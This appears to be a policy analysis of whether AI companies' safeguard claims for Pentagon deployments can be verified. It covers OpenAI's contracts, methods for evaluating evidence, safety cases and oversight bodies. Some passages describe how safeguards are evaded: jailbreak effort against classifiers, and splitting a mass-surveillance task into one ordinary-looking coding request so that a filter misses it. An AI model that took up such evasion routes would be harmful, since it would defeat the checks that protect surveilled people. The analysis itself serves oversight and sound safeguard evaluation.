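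The amendment also provides for OpenAI engineers to work inside the military, helping government employees set up and use the system. They can be placed in "warfighting support settings", which include combatant commands, the headquarters that run American operations in a region or a field such as cyberspace. OpenAI has presented its cleared staff as one of the protections for its red lines. An engineer at a command would see more of how people use the model than Anthropic could with Claude Gov. But under the clause, as The Intercept describes it, her job is to make the system useful to the command. Any duty to look for misuse, or power to stop it, would have to come from another part of the contract, perhaps the blacked-out section.

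The two sides signed the amendment three days before the stronger surveillance wording of March 2, so it can't show whether that wording became binding. HigherGov lists the latest change to OpenAI's main agreement as March 31. That change could have added the March 2 wording, or it could have been routine, such as the extension of the agreement to June 2027.

### The Cyber Command contract

OpenAI was also working for U.S. Cyber Command, the combatant command for military operations in computer networks. HigherGov (2025) lists an agreement worth $3.5 million for "AI platform training", running from October 16, 2025 to October 15, 2026. It was in force on March 2, when OpenAI announced that the Pentagon had "affirmed" that intelligence agencies "like the NSA" would not use its services. Poulson pointed out the overlap in *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed amid degradation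 of transparency*.

The contract doesn't show that OpenAI's statement was false. The NSA is an intelligence agency, while Cyber Command is a separate military body that defends networks and attacks those of adversaries. The statement also concerned the new agreement for classified networks, which OpenAI signed four months after the Cyber Command contract began.

It isn't clear what OpenAI supplied, either. "AI platform training" could mean courses for staff, and the product code in the record is in the federal category for education and training. But the record classifies the agreement as a prototype, which would be an odd label for a course. Poulson notes that Cyber Command attacked Iranian communications in preparation for the war, but gives no evidence that it used OpenAI's models in the attack.

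The contract shows how narrow the assurance is. The NSA and Cyber Command are so closely linked that one officer, Paul Nakasone, led both at once before he joined OpenAI's board. Poulson asked OpenAI how it had handled the possible conflict of interest, but the company did not respond. The record describes the award as competed, and Poulson reports no evidence that Nakasone influenced it. A ban covering only the NSA might not stop an officer who leads both bodies from having Cyber Command use a language model to sort intercepted messages. Whether that would be lawful depends on the rules for sharing the data, and OpenAI has published no contract term that addresses the question.

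Few people seem to have noticed the contract before Poulson wrote about it in March, although it was OpenAI's largest publicly recorded payment from the federal government. The government leaves agreements of this type out of USASpending.gov, its main public spending site. The official website that lists them has required a login since late February.

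## How an outsider can test a safety claim

People outside the Pentagon and its suppliers can test a company's safety claim by asking six questions about it, even though few of them will ever read one of these contracts in full and fewer will see a filter working on a classified network.

1. Which harm does the claim rule out? A useful answer names a use and the people who might attempt it. "Responsible use" does neither.
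2. By what mechanism? Laws, contracts and policies forbid a use, while filters and refusals can actually block it.
3. Can that mechanism observe the facts that make a use forbidden? If a search is forbidden because a broker sold the data, the company should be able to explain how its filter would learn that.
4. Who can switch it off or change it? This includes anyone who can move a threshold, order a retrained model, amend the contract or rewrite a policy that the contract relies on.
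5. Who has tested it in the deployed configuration? That means the same version of the model, with the same settings and surrounding software, facing the kinds of user it will really have.
6. What happens when it fails? Somebody has to find out, be free to report it and be able to stop the use.

A safeguard is adequate only if every one of these questions has a good answer. A filter that recognizes every forbidden search may still protect nobody if the customer can turn it off. Where no answer is public, an outsider should write "unknown" rather than "no", because a secret safeguard may be excellent. But if a company keeps the answers secret, outsiders have to take its claim on trust, even if the company calls the claim verification.

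### Ranking the evidence

Evidence that a safeguard works is strong if people would rarely see that evidence when the safeguard doesn't work. Bayes' rule makes this exact:

odds afterward = odds before × P(evidence | it works) / P(evidence | it doesn't)

A company would almost always issue a reassuring statement, whether or not its safety filter worked. Suppose it is 95% likely to do so if the filter works and 90% likely if the filter is useless. A reader who gave the filter a 50% chance of working should raise that to about 51% after seeing the statement. Now suppose skilled testers attack the filter, and a working filter has an 80% chance of passing while a useless one has a 10% chance. A pass should raise the same reader's estimate from 50% to about 89%.

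The testers' freedom to publish matters too. If the company commissions five such tests and releases only the best result, a useless filter has a 41% chance of passing at least once (1 − 0.9<sup>5</sup>, if the tests are independent). A published pass then raises the reader's confidence that the filter works to only 71%. Someone who doesn't know how many results the company held back can't tell how much confidence a pass justifies.

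| Evidence, weakest first | What it can establish | Nearest example |
|---|---|---|
| Press statement or unnamed source | Someone was willing to say it | The denials about "minimal refusal rates" |
| Specific description of the safeguard | What a tester should look for | OpenAI's February post |
| Contract text or sworn statement | What a party promised or admitted, with a penalty for breach or lying | The declarations about Claude Gov |
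| Developer's own test, with failures reported | How one version resisted certain attacks | Anthropic's classifier studies |
| Outside test of the public product | The same, from a tester with less interest in the result | The UK institute's work |
| Outside attack on the deployed system, with freedom to publish | Whether the safeguard works where people rely on it | None public |

This ranking applies to evidence about whether a safeguard works. A signed contract is better evidence of who can change the safeguard than any laboratory test.

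Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute also has a political reason for preferring outside assessment. She calls it a "subversion of democratic processes" when AI companies decide which risks to other people's lives are acceptable.

### Safety cases

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants. The developer must show how test results support a conclusion about harm, so a critic can point to any step that fails.

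*Making safeguard evaluations actionable*, which the AI Security Institute wrote with several research groups, outlines a safety case for safeguards against AI misuse. The developer first hires people to attack its safeguards and measures how much effort they need to get past them. It then feeds the result into an "uplift model", which *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) sets out in three steps. The developer estimates the risk without its AI, then the risk with the AI and its safeguards in place, and subtracts the first from the second.

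Suppose 100 people a year think about making a certain weapon, and two would put in the necessary time without AI. An unprotected chatbot shortens the work, so ten would go through with it. Safeguards add hours of searching for a jailbreak, and seven of those ten give up. The protected chatbot is then responsible for one extra attempt a year (three minus two), and the developer has to argue that this is acceptable. New jailbreaks will change the numbers, so the developer also needs a continuing source of evidence after release, such as a bounty program.

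The uplift model works because extra hours discourage amateurs. Anthropic's testers needed 27 hours, on average, to beat one of its older designs completely. That might put off a hobbyist, but a salaried analyst under orders could put in those hours in less than a working week. In a safety case for a classified network, the developer would therefore have to rely on something that does deter officials, such as the chance that an inspector finds out, instead of the time required.

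The AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* divides the work into five steps, and each needs some changes for the Pentagon.

The developer begins by turning its rules into requirements. In the institute's example, a ban on using the model for cyberattacks becomes a requirement that safeguards prevent such attacks, and the developer lists the attackers it has in mind. A Pentagon version should list at least an employee who breaks the rules, an office that misreads them, and leaders who have ordered a program the rules forbid. The safety case needs a separate argument for each.

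The next element is a plan for the safeguards inside the system, the safeguards that keep people out of it, and the safeguards that keep both effective over time. For a public chatbot, the developer runs most of these itself. On a classified network, the plan would have to name who is responsible for each one and set a deadline for the customer to install updates.

The institute wants third parties to gather or check the evidence. In comments to the US government, the Center for Democracy & Technology (CDT, 2024) warned that a developer's guardrails may not carry over to products that others build on its model, and it wanted testers to work in realistic deployment environments. For the Pentagon, that means testers with security clearances working on the real network or an exact copy. They should also attack the procedure around the filter, for example by posing as a military command that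 wants an exception and recording who grants it.

The last two steps are a schedule for retesting and a written justification. On a classified network, a new model, a changed threshold or a revised Pentagon policy should each trigger a new test. The institute suggests showing the justification to outside critics and publishing a redacted version, so its procedure already allows for secret material.

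### Who can look inside

**Cleared evaluators** can see the most if the customer gives them access. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* points out that state-backed testers can use national security information that private ones lack. But state-backed testers have less freedom to publish. According to techUK (2024), a British trade association, the institute keeps its methods confidential, releases only selected results and doesn't intend them to certify that a system is safe.

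Broadband Breakfast mentions voluntary testing run by the US National Security Agency under a June executive order. The NSA is well placed to look for foreign attackers, but it is part of the Pentagon, so it can't independently check what the Pentagon does.

**Inspectors general** investigate their own departments and can demand internal records. Their findings can be frank. FedScoop's *VA clinical staff rushed to use generative AI without oversight, watchdog finds* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs gave clinicians chatbots without a way to spot patterns of error, and that its leaders put fast access ahead of "safeguards deemed impractical". The Pentagon's inspector general does not appear to have published anything similar about GenAI.mil or the classified models. The law lets the defense secretary halt some of that office's investigations on national security grounds, though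 Congress has to be informed.

**The Government Accountability Office (GAO)**, which audits federal agencies for Congress, can examine classified programs but leaves the secret details out of its public reports. On October 14, 2026, it published a review of ten Pentagon AI projects out of more than 300, including tools for identifying targets and processing surveillance. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials on four projects said their requirements didn't match the department's principles for responsible AI, and officials on three didn't know whether anyone would monitor the system continuously after deployment.

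GAO got these answers by asking the officials in charge, so they are admissions rather than test results. They are credible because they embarrass the officials who gave them. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that GAO also found the Pentagon's responsible-AI office had filled only three of its ten posts by February. The Vanguard USA's *GAO*, a second-hand account, adds that the office's parent organization now answers to the under secretary for research and engineering. That under secretary, Emil Michael, negotiated with Anthropic over its red lines.

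**Congressional committees** can question officials in closed session and read classified papers. They can publish unclassified findings but rarely take the formal steps needed to release classified ones. According to Hendrix and Jackson's *Anticipating the Next Congress's Tech Investigations Agenda* (2026), Democrats gain control of both chambers, and with it the power to subpoena, on January 3, 2027. Subpoenas may not be enough, since *The Next Congress Needs to Reclaim Its Oversight*, in War on the Rocks, describes an administration that has refused outright to follow some of Congress's directions, which leaves lawmakers to use budgets and impeachment.

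**Courts** can order both sides to produce records, and judges can read secret ones in private. Most of what the public knows about Claude Gov's controls comes from Judge Lin's order. But a court can act only if someone with a legal injury sues. In *Clapper v. Amnesty International* (2013), the Supreme Court ruled that a group of lawyers, journalists and activists could not sue because they couldn't show that the government would intercept their communications. The people in the analyst's table of phone locations would have the same trouble. The government can also invoke the state secrets privilege to keep evidence out of a case.

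**Whistleblowers** may know exactly what happened but have the least freedom to describe it. Federal law protects a defense contractor's employee who reports certain kinds of wrongdoing, including violations of law related to the contract, to Congress, an inspector general or the GAO. That protection might not cover an OpenAI engineer with a security clearance who reported a lawful use that crossed one of the company's red lines. She could also face prosecution if she gave classified details to a reporter.

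Two newer inquiries may produce documents. The Federal Trade Commission has subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for records of recent security incidents, according to *October 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That inquiry concerns consumer protection, so it may never address military use. President Trump's new Super Intelligence Force is supposed to assess AI's risks within 120 days, but Michael is one of its vice chairs.

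### Whether the new audit rules reach classified use

State auditors can't inspect AI systems on classified networks, because a state can't give them federal clearances or send them into a Pentagon data center. Illinois SB 315 and California's registry of AI auditors may still affect how developers treat their public products. OpenAI told California's governor in October that it supports annual independent audits, according to Broadband Breakfast. That support can be sincere even if the audits don't cover its work for its most sensitive customer.

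The accord that six AI companies signed at the White House on September 29 provides for outside auditors, but it is voluntary (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). It therefore gives an auditor no right to access a classified system.

Anthropic also pledged in September to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators might learn a lot about training and private promises to customers. But working at Anthropic wouldn't let them read Claude Gov's prompts, because Anthropic can't read them either.

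The European Union's AI Act exempts AI systems sold or used exclusively for military, defense or national security purposes. A general-purpose model on sale to the European public is still covered if an army also buys it. But the Act's duties would then concern the civilian product, so they would not lead to a test of the Pentagon's configuration.

Congress has not filled the gap. In June the Senate Armed Services Committee approved a draft of the annual defense policy bill with rules for military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Covered systems would have to let a person intervene and keep records of how they selected targets. The Pentagon would also have to keep a repository of failures and near misses, which would have been useful before Minab. The draft relies on the Pentagon's operational test office to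 check these systems, but the administration's budget request would cut that office's funding by two thirds. The draft is also vaguer on domestic surveillance than competing Democratic bills.

War on the Rocks reports that the House narrowly passed its version in July and that Senate Democrats blocked the Senate version in protest over the Iran war. Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reports that negotiators were still working on a final text in November. As of early December, Congress does not appear to have enacted any of these limits.

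A separate bill from Senators Jim Banks and Kirsten Gillibrand would make large AI contractors report evasions of their safeguards and other worrying behavior by their models. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes deadlines of 72 hours for incidents such as stolen weights and seven days for serious flaws. The reports would go to the Pentagon, so they would help it watch its suppliers but wouldn't help anyone watch the Pentagon itself. The bill applies to deals worth at least $100 million, so whether it covers a contract with a $200 million ceiling could depend on whether the contract is valued at that ceiling or at the roughly $2 million the government has committed.

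Axios reported in April that Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to adopt a "five-second rule" for AI weapons, so that operators have at least a moment to think. Five seconds might help a sailor judge whether an approaching aircraft is hostile, but it would not have been long enough to find the satellite image that showed a soccer pitch in Minab.

### OpenAI's "cannot happen", question by question

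OpenAI's February claim that mass surveillance of Americans "cannot happen" under its deal is a good example because it is so definite.

OpenAI was ruling out mass surveillance by the Pentagon itself, so the harm and who might cause it are fairly clear, but it didn't say how many people make surveillance "mass". According to Transformer's *OpenAI's Pentagon red lines are a mirage*, Boaz Barak, who works on safety at OpenAI, wrote more specifically that the agreement does not permit the analysis of bulk data on Americans, such as location records from data brokers. The February clauses didn't support his claim about purchased data, though the March wording partly does.

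To prevent surveillance, OpenAI relies on all of its five protections except cloud-only deployment. Leaving that one out is fair, since surveillance can run in a data center. Of the other four, only the safety stack could stop a request before the model answers it.

It is doubtful that the stack can recognize the forbidden use. *Mass surveillance red lines and a crazy weekend*, a post written from OpenAI's side, concedes that "no safety stack can be perfect" but points to the "mass" nature of the forbidden use. This argument has some force against a program that has to send many requests.

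An officer could use an AI model for mass surveillance with a single request. The officer could ask for a program that matches phones to home addresses, test it on made-up data, and then run it on records for the whole country without using the model again. The filter would process only one ordinary programming request. The program might be part of a permitted project, such as checking whether foreign spies could trace the Army's own phones.

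OpenAI claims full discretion over its safety stack, so by its account the Pentagon can't switch the stack off. It is still unknown whether the Pentagon can refuse OpenAI's updates to the stack.

No public test covers the deployed configuration, and even a very good test could not prove a claim that the system "cannot" do something. If testers make *n* independent attempts and none succeeds, they can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 3/*n*. To show that fewer than one attempt in 1,000 gets through, they would need about 3,000 failed attempts in a row, and those attempts would have to resemble what a real surveillance office would try.

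OpenAI says it can end the contract if the safeguards fail. A reply to the LessWrong post notes that if the contract is an "other transaction", a flexible kind of government agreement, OpenAI may have negotiated broader rights to leave than usual, but that outsiders don't know whether it did. OpenAI has also not published any duty to tell Congress or the public about a breach.

OpenAI's later statements make the remedy less clear. In *Strengthening democratic oversight in national security* (August 2026), OpenAI wrote that it "does not perform an oversight role over the government, nor should it", and that authorized agencies and oversight bodies should judge whether government conduct is lawful. OpenAI can hold that view and still check its own red lines, as it promised in February. But if it found a use that crossed a red line and broke no law, the oversight bodies would have nothing illegal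 to investigate, and OpenAI would have to choose between ending the contract and letting the use continue.

The public evidence would have supported a more modest statement from OpenAI that its contract forbids deliberate tracking of Americans, that it plans to run filters which may catch some attempts, and that it may leave if it learns of a breach. Even the statement about the contract assumes that the March wording became binding. On the ranking of evidence, the claim that OpenAI's filters prevent surveillance has no support stronger than a specific description.

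### The other cases

| Case | Harm at issue | Who can change the safeguard | Best public evidence | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palantir's proposed filter | Certain uses of the models | No public answer | One side's account in a leaked memo | What information the filter would have received |
| Anthropic's classifiers | Help with chemical, biological and similar weapons | Anthropic | Its own tests with paid outside attackers | How they perform on a classified network |
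| Google's filters | Uses Google says it opposes | Google, reportedly at the government's request | Unnamed sources | The clause itself, and whether anyone has used it |
| Claude Gov | Mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare | Anthropic, through a new model that the Pentagon accepts | Court findings and sworn declarations | How often it refuses forbidden requests |
| Human review in Maven | Strikes on the wrong target | The Pentagon | Press accounts of the Minab strike and its causes | How often reviewers reject a target |
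| "Minimal refusal rates" | Refusals too weak to enforce a red line | OpenAI and the Pentagon, by amendment | A released document that both sides disown | The signed text and the model's actual refusal rates |

The evidence is best for Anthropic's classifiers, which address a harm that both the developer and the customer want to prevent. The best evidence about who controls the safeguard comes from Claude Gov.

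### What the public could know without learning secrets

The Pentagon has good reasons to hide some of this. A list of blocked prompts or the exact threshold would help an attacker avoid the filter. The requests may reveal targets, informants or the limits of a satellite. Even the number of requests from one command could show an enemy that the command is preparing an operation.

None of these reasons for secrecy applies to who controls the filters. A company could state, without helping an enemy, that it sets the threshold, that the customer must install updates within 14 days, and that a named office may override a block. It could also name the bodies that may read the logs and publish its surveillance and weapons clauses in full. OpenAI has already published several clauses from a classified agreement, with no obvious damage.

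Releasing numbers is harder but possible. US intelligence agencies already publish yearly counts of some kinds of surveillance, and telephone and internet companies are allowed to report, in broad ranges, the national security demands they receive. The Pentagon could publish annual ranges for blocked requests and confirmed violations across all its commands.

A count of blocked requests means little by itself, because a zero could mean that nobody misused the model or that the filter missed every violation. Testers can partly resolve this by planting forbidden requests and counting how many the filter flags. Suppose they plant 500 in a year and the filter flags 430, or 86%, give or take about three percentage points. If the filter also flags 43 real violations, there were probably about 50 in all (43 divided by 0.86). This estimate will be too low if real violators disguise their requests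 better than the testers do, so an outside team should write the planted ones.

In its August post, OpenAI said that over a year it plans to spend $5 million on training, technical support and credits for government oversight bodies, and to try out tools that let reviewers trace how a model contributed to a decision. The findings will stay with authorized officials, so the public will learn of them only if those officials publish a summary.

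If the government can ask Google to loosen its filters, the most useful figure may be a yearly count of such requests and how many Google granted. Outsiders would learn more about the protection from that count than from a detection rate measured before the changes.
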